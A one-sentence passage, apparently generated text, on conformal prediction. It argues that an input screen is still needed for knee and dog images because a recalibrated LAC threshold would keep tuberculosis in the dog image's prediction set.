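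The screen is still needed for the knee and dog images, because almost any recalibrated LAC threshold will leave tuberculosis in the dog image's prediction set.
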